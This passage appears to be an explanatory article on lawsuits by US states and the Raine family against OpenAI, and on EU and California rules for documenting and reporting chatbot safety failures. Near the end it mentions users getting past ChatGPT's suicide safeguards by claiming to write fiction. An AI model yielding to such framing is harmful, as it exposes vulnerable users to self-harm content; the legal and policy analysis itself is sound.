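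Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general filed separate suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of accusations than to eight independent ones. The states accuse the company of giving dangerous medical advice and making unfounded safety claims, and they point out that some of its safeguards are easy to circumvent.

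In the states' lawsuits, a workaround can count against the company. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) explain in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. If OpenAI advertised a safeguard that a child could talk her way past, her success is evidence for the states, and blaming her would do little to defend what the company told the public. So far, the suits have produced accusations but no findings.

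Few laws require companies to record such failures before somebody sues. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. These companies must also report serious incidents to regulators, which can include a death or serious harm to someone's health. But the Act doesn't require them to publish those reports, so a family gathering evidence may never see them.

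California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. It's debatable whether a general chatbot like ChatGPT counts as a companion. Even if it does, the count would be the wrong measure for this dispute, because it would include referrals like the 100 or more that OpenAI cites in its defence against the Raines, but not answers like those the family says were harmful.

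Utah's reporting requirement for Doctronic has already led to published figures, and a regulator could require adversarial test results to be reported in the same way.

In Raine, the most useful records may emerge in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The family could ask how many users had got past ChatGPT's suicide safeguards before April 2025 by saying they were writing fiction, and what OpenAI did when it found out. If the parties settle first, the public may never learn the answers.
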